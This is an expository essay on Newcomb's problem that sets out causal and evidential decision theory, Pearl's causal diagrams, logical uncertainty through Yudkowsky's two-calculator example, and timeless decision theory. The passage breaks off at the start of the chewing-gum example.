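# Newcomb's problem and the two calculators: logical uncertainty in timeless decision theory

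## Newcomb's problem and causal diagrams before 2009

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. The agent makes a choice that someone else has already predicted, and the prediction affects how much money the agent receives. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice since 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposed a new view of the problem, in which the predictor resembles a second pocket calculator working out the same sum as the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was responding to two older theories of rational choice, and he restated both using causal diagrams before adding his own ideas.

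### The problem

In Yudkowsky's telling, a superintelligence from another galaxy, the Predictor, sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The Predictor put the million in box B if it expected you to one-box and left the box empty if it expected you to two-box. It has moved on to its next game, so nothing you do now can change the contents. You have watched it play a thousand of these games against people like you, some one-boxers and some two-boxers, and it was right every time.

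| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and then in the 1969 article that made it famous. He favored two-boxing, though he suspected that a proper solution would need to go deeper than his.

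The general public, by contrast, mostly favored taking only box B. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's report on the letters *Scientific American* readers had sent in after an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only box B and 37 would take both. Most of the rest denied that the situation was possible.

In Nozick's version, the Predictor also leaves box B empty if it expects you to decide by something like a coin flip, so the box's contents depend a little on how you choose as well as what you choose. Yudkowsky drops this condition and supposes that the Predictor is equally reliable however you reach your decision.

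### Two rules for choosing

Both theories start from expected utility. You list the outcomes an act might have, put a number on how much you value each one, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Then you choose the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability they use.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you weight each outcome x by its probability given that you perform act a:

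E[u(a)] = Σₓ u(x) · p(x | a)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you weight it by its probability if you bring a about:

E[u(a)] = Σₓ u(x) · p(x | do(a))

The first rule amounts to choosing the act whose performance would be the best news, and the second to choosing the act with the best expected effects. The two rules usually agree, since an act is usually good news because of its effects.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the Predictor is always right and utility is just dollars. Given that you one-box, box B is certainly full, so an evidential theorist values one-boxing at $1,000,000. Given that you two-box, box B is certainly empty, so she values two-boxing at $1,000. She therefore one-boxes, and she would do so even if the Predictor were far from perfect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, and the same calculation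 then gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The break-even accuracy is 50.05%, a figure that many of Gardner's correspondents worked out for themselves.

The causal theorist reasons that the box is already full or already empty. Call her probability that it is full q. Since her act has no effect on the contents, q is the same whichever act she is considering:

One-boxing: q × $1,000,000

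Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q. According to the dominance argument, an act that does better in each possible state of the world is the better act, provided it doesn't influence which state obtains. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see inside but can't signal to you. Whatever she sees, you would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

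The causal theorist knows that the Predictor will have foreseen this argument. If she is sure that she is a two-boxer, her q is close to zero, so she compares getting nothing with getting $1,000. She takes both boxes even though she expects to leave with only $1,000. Nozick made this point against the letter-writers who thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the Predictor.

People hold on to a rule that reliably costs them a million dollars largely because of cases like one that Nozick retells in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease and carried only the dominant gene for it, while T did not have the gene. The gene also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father, so he signs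 up to play baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it's hard to disagree. The man's choice can't change who his father is, and taking up baseball only hides a symptom. Yet his calculation has the same form as the evidential theorist's calculation for Newcomb's problem.

Nozick cautioned that we can't decide an unclear case the same way as a clear one merely because nobody has found a difference between them, since whatever makes the case unclear may also be a reason to decide it differently. So one-boxers need to explain how the Predictor differs from the gene, and two-boxers need to explain why the two cases feel so different.

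The do(a) formula is a late way of writing the causal rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis using the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", in place of the ordinary conditional probability. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a detailed version of this idea in 1978, and Lewis published his own version in 1981, based on hypotheses about what depends causally on what. All of these versions support two-boxing. Yudkowsky used the do() version because it comes with a method for calculating the probabilities, and that method requires a diagram.

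### Seeing a wet sidewalk and making one

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method. Yudkowsky borrows Pearl's standard example from *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's book *Causality*. The example has five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on, whether the sidewalk is wet and whether it is slippery. A causal diagram is a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here arrows run from season to rain and to sprinkler, from both of those to wet, and from wet to slippery. The arrows never form a loop.

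The missing arrows carry information too. No arrow runs from season to slippery, because the time of year makes a sidewalk slippery only by way of making it wet. Thanks to these gaps, the probability of any complete state of affairs breaks up into small factors, one for each variable given its direct causes:

p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wet | rain, sprinkler) · p(slippery | wet)

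Yudkowsky assigns illustrative probabilities to one such state. There is a 25% chance that it is summer. In summer, there is an 80% chance of no rain and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on. If the sprinkler is on and there is no rain, the sidewalk is wet 99% of the time, and a wet sidewalk is slippery 80% of the time. Multiplying these gives the state a probability of just under 5%.

So far this is ordinary probability, which allows inference in both directions. Rain makes a wet sidewalk more likely, and a wet sidewalk is evidence of rain. The correlation leaves open whether rain wets sidewalks, wet sidewalks cause rain, or some third thing causes both (Yudkowsky's example is pink rabbits from inside the hollow Earth). You can test these explanations by intervening. If you pour water on the sidewalk and no rain comes, that rules out the second. If you then seed the clouds and the sidewalk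 gets wet, that rules out the third.

Pearl turned this kind of interference into an operation on the diagram. To intervene on a variable, you cut every arrow that leads into it and fix its value. If you pour the water yourself, the arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet disappear, and the factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler) drops out of the product while the other factors stay the same. The sidewalk is now more likely to be slippery, because the arrow from wet to slippery remains. The chance of rain on a summer's day is still 20%, though someone who merely saw the wet sidewalk would have to raise that estimate. This is why p(x | do(a)), the probability of x when you set a, can differ from p(x | a), the probability of x when you observe a.

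Yudkowsky then draws the orthodox diagram of Newcomb's problem. An arrow runs from your state of mind at 7 a.m. to the Predictor, who examines it and either fills box B or leaves it empty at 7:30. A line of influence also runs from your state of mind to your act at 8 a.m. No arrow runs from the act to the box, but the two correlate because they share a cause, just as the scholar's career and his disease do. When the causal theorist evaluates do(one-box) or do(two-box), she cuts the arrow into her act. This removes the only path between the act and the contents of box B, so she uses the same q for both options. Yudkowsky remarks that, from the evidential side, this is "the cleverest argument ever devised for predictably losing $999,000".

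### Screening off and the Markov condition

Besides showing what happens under intervention, a causal diagram shows which facts stop being informative once you know others. If you know that the sidewalk is wet, learning that it is autumn tells you nothing more about whether it is slippery, so wetness screens off slipperiness from the season. In general, C screens off S from E when p(E | C and S) = p(E | C), meaning that S adds no information about E once you know C. Wetness is an intermediate cause, but a shared cause can also screen off one variable from another. Rain and the sprinkler are correlated through the season, and if the owner sets the sprinkler in advance by the time of year, they are independent once you know the season.

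Knowledge can also create a correlation, but only when you learn about a common effect. Even if you know the season, finding the sidewalk wet and seeing that it isn't raining makes the sprinkler the likely cause. The correlation between the Predictor's box and your choice comes from a common cause instead.

In the 1980s, Ellery Eells used this to argue that EDT would recommend two-boxing if your beliefs and desires produce both your choice and the prediction, and you can tell by introspection what they are. You would then already know the common cause, so your choice would give you no further evidence about box B, and the probability that the box is full would be the same given either act. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt urge that is supposed to reveal the common cause. It is much less secure than the arithmetic. Paul Horwich objected that a person may know her desires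 and still be unsure how they lead to her choice, so her choice can surprise her and still give her evidence about the box.

Every diagram of this kind assumes that the background factors it leaves out are independent of one another, which is what Yudkowsky means by the Markov condition. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, treats each variable as an exact function of its direct causes and one such factor, which stands for everything the modeller doesn't know or hasn't bothered to include. All the randomness comes from these factors. If the condition holds, then once you know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. The diagram yields wrong probabilities when the condition fails.

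Yudkowsky shows the failure with dice. He rolls a die and sends copies of the number in sealed envelopes to Outer Mongolia and Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls a second die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. These two rolls are timed so that not even light could get from one to the other before both are over, so neither can affect the other.

The envelopes in Mongolia and on Neptune contain the same unknown number, and the sum in each place is that number plus the roll of a local die. The number and both rolls are each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope number is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. The probability of a 10 in Mongolia and a 4 on Neptune is therefore zero. A causal diagram that mistakenly treats the envelope numbers as separate unknowns has two unconnected halves, which makes the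 sums independent. Each of these sums has a probability of 1 in 12, so the diagram gives the pair a probability of 1 in 144.

The mistake was to count one unknown number as two separate background factors. A dashed line between the two factors can mark that they are related, but the diagram then no longer determines the probabilities. It is better to give the envelope's number its own variable, with an arrow to each sum. The diagram then represents the correlation and shows that learning the envelope's number would remove it. If you learn that the envelope holds a 4, each sum is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 10. If you then learn that the Mongolian sum is 10, you can infer that the Mongolian die came up 6, but this doesn't help you guess the Neptunian sum.

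Yudkowsky, following Pearl, takes this as a general lesson about explanation. If two coins in widely separated places produced the same sequence of heads and tails for a thousand flips, nobody would accept that the match was a coincidence. People would look for a way that one coin affected the other, or for a common cause.

The dice also illustrate a stronger assumption about what an observer could know in principle. If you examine the envelope and both dice completely before anyone rolls, whatever you remain unsure of in Mongolia is unconnected to whatever you remain unsure of on Neptune. You may still be unable to work out how a die will land, but no event elsewhere could tell you anything more about it. Yudkowsky grants in a footnote that quantum physics complicates this considerably, but thinks the principle generally survives. On this view, full knowledge of the physical starting conditions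 removes every correlation between distant events. If two of them still seemed to match after a complete inspection, you would naturally conclude that the inspector had missed something.

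## Two calculators and one unknown product, 2009 to 2010

The match between two calculators can remain even after a complete inspection. Yudkowsky published a first version of this example in August 2009 on the forum Less Wrong. Wei Dai, another contributor, had asked why Yudkowsky hadn't said earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Logical uncertainty means not knowing the output of a fully specified computation, or some other consequence of what you already know.

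The reply, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), describes one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You know their exact initial conditions, so by the usual rules for causal diagrams, your remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of your remaining uncertainty about the other. But if you learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even before light could travel between them.

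Yudkowsky inferred that the diagram was missing a shared unknown, much as the faulty diagram of the dice was missing the number in the envelopes. In the comments, he said the main new idea in his theory was to put such unknowns into Pearl's diagrams and then intervene on the resulting diagrams.

### The inspection

The 2010 paper moves the calculators to Mongolia and Neptune, where the dice were, and gives them a harder multiplication, 678 × 987. Both will display their answers at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, Earth time, too close in time for a signal to travel between them. Before then, you visit both places, check each calculator transistor by transistor, and make sure it is about to multiply 678 by 987. You don't do the multiplication yourself. Yudkowsky then tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and asks whether it would be fair to say you give each a 50% probability.

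The answer is 669186. You could have worked out that it ends in 6 by multiplying the last digits, since 8 × 7 is 56, but the example assumes you didn't. You have already seen everything there is to see in both places, and you are uncertain only because you haven't done a few seconds of arithmetic.

Yudkowsky wants a diagram that fits three facts: you have inspected the complete initial state of both calculators, you don't know which symbols will appear on the screens, and you expect the same symbols on both. An ordinary causal diagram can fit any two of these, but not all three.

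### Six variables

His solution has six variables. The first, F, is the factory, perhaps in Taiwan, that made both calculators. Arrows run from F to CM and CN, the physical states of the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune. This part of the diagram explains why two machines so far apart are built alike.

Next comes OP, the unknown output of 678 × 987. Yudkowsky calls it the "Platonic output", and it is an example of a logical node, a variable that stands for the result of a computation. No arrow leads into it. Arrows lead out of it to OM and ON, the numbers that appear on the two screens, and each screen also has an arrow from its own calculator. Written as functions, the diagram looks like this:

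F = f₁(u₁)

CM = f₂(F)

CN = f₃(F)

OP = f₄(u₄)

OM = f₅(OP, CM)

ON = f₆(OP, CN)

The only background factors are u₁, which covers what you don't know about the factory, and u₄, which covers what you don't know about the product. They are independent, so the diagram meets the Markov condition. The screens need no background factors of their own, because you trust the calculators to work, and a working calculator displays the right answer.

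F is a common cause of both displays, but it can't do this job alone, because it affects the displays only through the calculators, which you have inspected. If F were the only common cause, then once you knew CM and CN, you could learn nothing more about the screens from the factory, or about one screen from the other. The same would be true if you had inspected the factory instead. A shared origin explains why the machines are alike, which you already knew from inspecting them, but not why they should both show the same answer to a problem you haven't worked out. Two calculators from unrelated factories, with quite different circuits, would agree just as reliably.

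OP is a latent node, which nobody observes directly. You learn its value from a physical process that you believe follows it. Yudkowsky's example is a hand calculator set to the same multiplication. If you read its display, you know OP, and so you know what will appear in Mongolia and on Neptune. You could also use pencil and paper or work it out in your head, which is a physical process in your neurons. Once you know OP, it screens off the two displays from each other, and any remaining sources of error, such as a stray particle hitting a circuit, are independent in the two places.

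### What the missing node would cost

To get the probability of a pair of displays, you take each possible value of OP, work out how likely that pair would be, and add up the results in proportion to how likely each value is:

p(OM, ON | CM, CN) = Σ p(OP) · p(OM | OP, CM) · p(ON | OP, CN)

The probability that both calculators display 669186 is 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0, or 50%. If Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168, each term contains a zero, so the probability is zero. If you delete OP, the displays become independent given CM and CN, and the probability of any pair is 0.5 × 0.5.

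| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Without OP | With OP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

Yudkowsky turns these numbers into bets. You might eagerly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolia calculator shows 669186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Neptune calculator shows 669168. Each ticket is worth $5 with or without OP, so bets on a single calculator can't reveal a problem.

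Bets on both screens can reveal the effect of leaving out OP. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. Someone who leaves out OP gives this a 25% chance and values the ticket at $25, so she would gladly buy it for 10 cents. You would refuse it at that price because it pays only if the calculators disagree.

If the ticket says "or" instead of "and", costs $2 and pays $2.10, the buyer is certain to make 10 cents, because one of the two conditions will hold whichever number is the product. Yudkowsky calls this "free money". Someone who leaves out OP calculates a 75% chance of winning, values the ticket at less than $1.58, and turns it down. She makes this mistake, and the earlier one of buying an "and" ticket that can't win, even though her probabilities for each screen taken separately are sensible.

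### Computations and algorithms

All this relies on the two calculators doing the same computation, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from an algorithm. An algorithm is a template, such as "multiply by X", whose output depends on X and on the number you feed in. If you set X to 987 and feed in 678, you have the computation 678 × 987, which has exactly one output.

Yudkowsky assumes that the same computation has the same output wherever it happens, and notes that nobody has yet found a place where 2 + 2 = 5. This assumption would not be safe for algorithms, because two calculators can both be multiplying and show different results if someone typed different numbers into them. A single node for the output of "multiplication" would therefore produce contradictions.

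In the 2009 comments he mentions another rule, that two statements share a node if each implies the other. So for anyone who knows that order doesn't matter in multiplication, 987 × 678 would also belong to OP.

### Knowing everything that follows

OP would be unnecessary for a logically omniscient agent, one that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. After fully inspecting the calculators, such an agent would know that both screens were going to show 669186. It would have no uncertainty left for OP to represent, and a complete inspection would once again rule out learning anything from distant events. Yudkowsky uses probabilities for computations because "we do not always have enough computing power to know what we believe".

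*Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, points out that probability theory usually assumes logical omniscience. To judge how well evidence fits a hypothesis, you need to know what the hypothesis implies, and the standard theory assumes that you do. Bloom and Demski give the example of whether the googolth digit of π is odd, where the answer is fixed but you don't know it, and a probability of 50% seems about right.

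Yudkowsky says that the dice are different because, once you have inspected them, nothing elsewhere can help you predict them, whereas the calculator in your hand lets you predict what the one on Neptune will show. The contrast is less sharp than that. If the laws of physics determine how the inspected die will land, then its landing also follows from things you know but haven't worked out, and you could predict it from an exactly matching throw on Neptune. Real throws are almost never that alike. Calculators are useful because they can carry out the same computation even when they differ in many physical details.

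### Can a product have a probability?

Some statisticians would object to the diagram from the start. They would say that the product of 678 and 987 is a fixed number that either is or isn't 669186, so it makes no sense to say it has a 50% chance of being 669186. This objection is most natural for frequentists, who define probability as long-run frequency in repeated trials.

Yudkowsky replies that people often assign probabilities to things that are already fixed. A die roll written down in a sealed envelope is as fixed as any product, yet most people who haven't seen it would give a 4 a probability of one in six. He borrows another example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a churning barrel of 30 red balls and 10 white ones. The balls may well move entirely predictably, and someone with a good enough computer model could tell which would come out next. We give red a probability of 75% because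 we have no such model. On this view, a probability measures someone's ignorance, regardless of whether more observation or more arithmetic would remove it.

He also says he flipped a coin to decide which of the two candidate products to list first. Would the objector accept a 50% probability that the first one is correct? A determined frequentist could answer that the coin has already landed, but she would have to say the same about the envelope.

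In the reply Yudkowsky considers much stronger, a frequentist measures the mass of a particle, which can't be negative, by a procedure that gives a range containing the true value 95% of the time. Because of instrument errors, the range comes out as −0.5 to −0.1. She won't say that the mass is unlikely to lie in that range, only that the procedure usually works. But if someone held a gun to her head and demanded to know whether the mass was in the range, she would say no. If she repeated the measurement and got a range of 0.01 to 0.3, she would say yes under the same threat. He argues that whatever she used to make those choices is what a Bayesian means by probability.

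He then applies this to the calculators. You must choose between two gambles. In the first, someone shoots you if the product is 669186. In the second, someone shoots you unless a fair coin comes up heads four times in a row, which gives you about a 94% chance of dying. Yudkowsky thinks that a sensible person who can't do the multiplication takes the first, and that by offering many such choices at different odds we could show that her probability is very close to 50%. (He let a coin decide which number to put in the first gamble. It picked the true product, so his sensible person gets shot. With a gun to your head, it would be worth multiplying 8 by 7.)

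He acknowledges that this argument belongs to decision theory and has no force in probability theory itself. Anyone who has to act must weigh the possibilities somehow, and the expected utility formula works only with numbers. He allows that decision theorists might give up probabilities if someone invented a better formula that used some other measure of belief.

Yudkowsky connects this argument to the Dutch book argument, according to which a bookmaker can sell you bets that are certain to lose you money if your degrees of belief break the rules of probability. This raises a harder problem, because the usual rules give every logical truth a probability of 1, so giving the correct product, 669186, a probability of 50% already breaks them. A bookmaker who has done the multiplication can charge you 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the product is 669168, and you are certain to lose. The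 forced choices therefore show that you need a probability for 669186, but the standard theory would accept only 100%.

This difficulty was known long before the two-calculator problem. In the 1960s the statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem is entirely general, because the theory requires you to act on the logical implications of everything you know.

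### What Yudkowsky leaves open

In Yudkowsky's account, our uncertainty about the product behaves like a cause, and it obeys the same rules of dependence and screening off as our uncertainty about rain. He warns against reading the arrow from OP to a screen on Neptune as a claim that a number moves matter. Nor is he claiming that computations exist in a realm of their own, and he says that anyone who wants objective reality should look at physicists' diagrams of particles. Fundamental physics doesn't contain calculators either, yet a diagram with a node labelled "calculator" can yield good predictions.

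The diagram therefore mixes two kinds of ignorance. One is about which physically possible world is actual. The other also includes what he calls impossible possible worlds, such as a world where 678 × 987 is 669168. You can reason sensibly about such a world until you notice that it is logically impossible.

The paper gives no method for setting the probabilities. In the example, the 50% comes from being told that there are two candidates and having no reason to favor either. For harder cases, Yudkowsky says that "ask a human mathematician" will do for the moment. In 2009, a commenter had complained that nobody knew how to give a probability to a statement like P = NP (that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), or whether doing so made sense. Yudkowsky answered that people use logical uncertainty intuitively all the time, with apparently good results, and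 that a causal diagram needs some way to represent that uncertainty. But he agreed that he had no formal theory, and said he had only marked off a handful of easy inferences and attached them to causal diagrams.

His own institute, MIRI, still had no such theory in 2015. That year its *New report* introduced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein on reasoners that know a program and the language it is written in, but not what the program outputs. They wrote that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind, and that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed.

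## The predictor as a second calculator: the 2010 case against causal and evidential decision theory

A decision is also the output of a computation, and a Predictor could work out that output in advance. To make the comparison with the calculators exact, Yudkowsky introduces Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that allows perfect copying. The idea of moving a mind to such hardware comes from the AI researcher Hans Moravec, who imagined tiny machines replacing the neurons of a living brain one at a time until the whole mind could be moved to a computer. Readers who doubt this could happen to a human can imagine another species that already runs on such hardware.

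### Andy at 7 a.m. and at 8 a.m.

Andy arrives at 7 a.m., and the experimenters copy him and his surroundings, then run the copy forward. The simulated Andy hears a recording saying that they have already filled box B or left it empty, then chooses. If the simulated Andy takes only box B, they put the million in the real box B, and if he takes both boxes, they leave it empty. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording, which is now true, and chooses. Any money he wins appears in his bank account.

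This meets the causal theorist's conditions, since nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can affect the box. Yet unless the hardware fails, the forecast must be right, just as the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune must give the same result. Yudkowsky also offers the story as an answer to philosophers who think Newcomb's problem is logically impossible.

An observer could examine Andy completely at 7 a.m. and still lack the computing power to work out what he will do. She would expect the simulated choice and the real one to match all the same. Andy's state at 7 a.m. therefore fails to screen off one choice from the other, and the diagram needs a logical node, D, for the output of his decision computation:

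A7 → S and A7 → C

D → S and D → C

S → B

Here A7 is Andy's state at 7 a.m., S is the simulated choice, C is the real choice at 8 a.m. and B is the content of box B. A7 corresponds to the calculators' factory and D to the unknown product. If the observer thinks Andy's computation has a 60% chance of outputting one-boxing, she must also think box B has a 60% chance of being full. The same goes for Andy when he makes a rough guess about himself.

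### Adding the node and setting it

Up to this point the diagram only describes what someone should believe. Yudkowsky stresses that a person can use it without accepting his rule for action, timeless decision theory (TDT), under which you choose as if you were setting D:

E[u(a)] = Σₓ u(x) · p(x | do(D = a))

A causal theorist can accept the node and still take both boxes. She sets C, the physical act, and cuts the arrows into it from A7 and D. Suppose she assigns probability q to D being one-boxing. Cutting those arrows doesn't change D, so S still follows D, box B still follows S, and the box is full with probability q whichever act she considers. Two-boxing therefore pays $1,000 more, as it did in the older diagram.

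A timeless agent sets D instead. If she sets it to one-boxing, the simulation and the act both follow, and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to two-boxing, she gets $1,000.

In an earlier forum post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had treated the two steps as one. Gary Drescher, who had proposed his own decision theory, wondered whether Yudkowsky was in effect assuming his favored answer by altering every instance of a computation whenever he altered one. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the calculators on Mars and Venus, then wrote, "From this, I would argue, TDT follows". But the example justifies only the shared node. A causal theorist who bets correctly on the two screens still needs a reason to set D rather than C.

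The same post explains why an agent should set her output instead of supposing that she has observed it. Suppose an agent's sixth possible action is worth 6 and her seventh is worth 7. She values the seventh correctly and then considers the sixth. "I always choose the best action," she reasons, "so if I choose the sixth, it must be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but it gives her the wrong value. Setting the output blocks this inference because it cuts the output off from the reasons that would normally produce it.

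### One computation with two answers

Yudkowsky's main argument for setting D concerns Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand games. Whenever another player takes only box B, Bob correctly infers that the box is full. When his own turn comes, he expects the Predictor to have foreseen that he would two-box, so he concludes that if he took only box B, it would be empty.

If the Predictor simulated Bob as it did Andy, then Bob is imagining a world in which the simulation two-boxes and the real Bob one-boxes, though both run the same computation. Bob can see that this is impossible. He is like someone who imagines 678 × 987 coming to 669186 in one place and 669168 in another, not like a mathematician reasoning about a conjecture that may turn out to be false. Yudkowsky proposes that nobody should evaluate an act by imagining a world they can already see is logically inconsistent.

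Yudkowsky concedes that a timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, because her computation has only one possible output and she considers others. He defends this by saying that she doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible. Even if she is nearly certain that she will one-box, she hasn't established it as a logical fact while further thought might change her mind.

Yudkowsky also objects that Bob treats his own game as an exception. One diagram correctly predicted a thousand games, but Bob replaces it with a different one for the game he is in. The timeless agent can keep the original diagram, because no arrow leads into D and so setting D removes nothing. A causal theorist may doubt that this matters, because predicting what someone will do and working out what to do are different tasks, and Pearl's method always changes the diagram for the second.

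### The side bet and the outside force

In another argument, a causal agent loses money on a bet he expects to profit from. Suppose the Predictor has filled box B in 63 of its last 100 games, and the agent, who doesn't yet know what he will do, puts the chance of a full box at 63%. He values one-boxing at $630,000 and two-boxing at $631,000. A third button takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on box B being full, returning $500 if it is. He expects to make 0.63 × $500 − $100, or $215, on the bet, so he presses the third button. But the Predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left box B empty. The agent leaves with $900, $100 less than an ordinary two-boxer gets.

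A causal agent can avoid this loss if he is sure that he will take both boxes, because he then puts the chance of a full box near zero and refuses the bet. Yudkowsky accepts this and concludes that a causal agent has to know his decision before he makes it. That is awkward to require of someone who is still deliberating, but it gives him no reason to one-box.

A causal agent who is sure he will two-box predicts that one-boxing would get him nothing. If he one-boxes once out of curiosity, he finds a million dollars. He can say that the Predictor foresaw his curiosity, but then he has changed his own prediction to suit the experiment. A timeless agent gets what she predicted whichever option she tries.

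Yudkowsky lets the causal theorist answer with a different experiment. Suppose an outside force unknown to the Predictor presses the button for box B alone. A habitual two-boxer would then get nothing, as he predicted. If the force made a habitual one-boxer take both boxes, she would be $1,000 richer. The causal theorist says this is the proper way to imagine acting differently.

This is a good reply, and it also helps with Bob's inconsistency. If an outside force moves Bob's hand, his act is no longer the output of his computation, so he doesn't have to imagine one computation with two outputs. Similarly, pouring water on a sidewalk breaks the usual connection between rain and wetness without creating a contradiction.

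But no outside force moves Bob's hand when he decides. His act is whatever his computation outputs, and he is trying to decide what that output should be. This seems to me the best reason to set D, but it rests on a view of what choosing is, and a causal theorist could reject that view whatever the result of any experiment. Yudkowsky calls all three theories "eternally unfalsifiable". Followers of each theory can use it to correctly predict the results of the acts they perform, and the theories disagree about the results of acts that nobody performs.

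### Could Andy be the simulation?

Some causal theorists say they can one-box without a logical node. Andy can't tell whether he is the original or the copy, because he hears the same recording either way. If he is the copy, his choice causes the experimenters to fill the box or leave it empty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes how CDT can recommend one-boxing to an agent who takes both possibilities seriously.

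The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, does the sums. Suppose Andy thinks he is equally likely to be either, and that he wants the original Andy to have the money whichever he is. If he is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. If he is the simulation, it gains the original $1,000,000. The expected gain is:

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Andy doesn't need anything like even odds. One-boxing wins as long as his chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

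Andy's desires do matter. A simulated Andy who cares only about himself has nothing to gain, since the experimenters will presumably switch him off after he chooses. A selfish Andy should therefore act as if he were the original, and CDT then tells him to take both boxes. Neal finds this kind of selfishness bizarre, partly because a person who cared only about his present self would have no reason to care about his future self either. But decision theories normally take an agent's desires as given, and this defence doesn't work for agents who are selfish in this way.

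It also depends on how the Predictor works. As a schoolboy, Carl Friedrich Gauss was asked to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and saw at once that the answer was 5050, because they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Yudkowsky concludes that "A fast computation may faithfully simulate a slow computation." A Predictor might leave out anything that makes no difference to Andy's choice, such as the color of his walls. It might simply notice that Andy follows CDT and that CDT recommends two-boxing in the ordinary version of the problem.

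That last forecast takes one line of reasoning and doesn't simulate anyone hearing a recording and wondering which boxes to take. If Andy knows that the Predictor works this way, he knows that he is the original, and as a causal theorist he takes both boxes. The timeless agent still one-boxes if the shortcut provably gives the same answer as her own computation, because the two outputs can then share a node.

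Neal doubts that anything short of a detailed simulation could predict human beings almost perfectly, because someone's choice might depend on a memory that happens to surface or a pencil lead that breaks. He thinks two-boxing is right when the prediction is cruder and based on the kinds of people who tend to one-box. His argument is weaker for people with settled views. Yudkowsky remarks that a philosopher who bothers to argue that tiny disturbances could sway a choice is probably opinionated enough to be easy to predict. Neal treats artificial minds, which are easy to copy, as a separate problem.

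### A Predictor that makes mistakes

Mathematicians already use computations that imperfectly predict the results of other computations. The Rabin–Miller test checks whether a number is prime, and a composite number passes a single round at most a quarter of the time. The chance that it passes ten independent rounds is below one in a million.

For a Predictor of this kind, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from D to the forecast and assigns it a probability. He chooses this direction because changing Andy's computation would change the forecast, but changing the forecast would not affect Andy. He admits this is somewhat ad hoc, and that diagrams designed for physical causes are poorly suited to uncertainty about proofs.

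The payoffs determine how good the forecast has to be. Suppose it tracks Andy's computation with probability r, and otherwise fills the box with some probability k that has nothing to do with his computation. If Andy sets D, his options are worth:

One-boxing: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × k × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − r) × k × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with k cancel, so one-boxing wins when r × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means r must exceed 0.001. If the Predictor flips a fair coin whenever it fails to track him, an r of 0.001 makes it right 50.05% of the time, which is the break-even accuracy for EDT.

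In general, though, r differs from accuracy. Yudkowsky notes that if every player so far had taken only box B, a Predictor could have a perfect record by filling it every time. Its forecast would not depend on any player's computation, so r would be zero, and a timeless agent who knew this would take both boxes.

### Chewing gum and the gene

None of this counts against EDT, which one-boxes in Andy's case and gives each option the same value as TDT does. Yudkowsky's case against it rests on a medical problem of the same type as Nozick's story about the scholar and the inherited disease. A gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Gum itself gives some protection:

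| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
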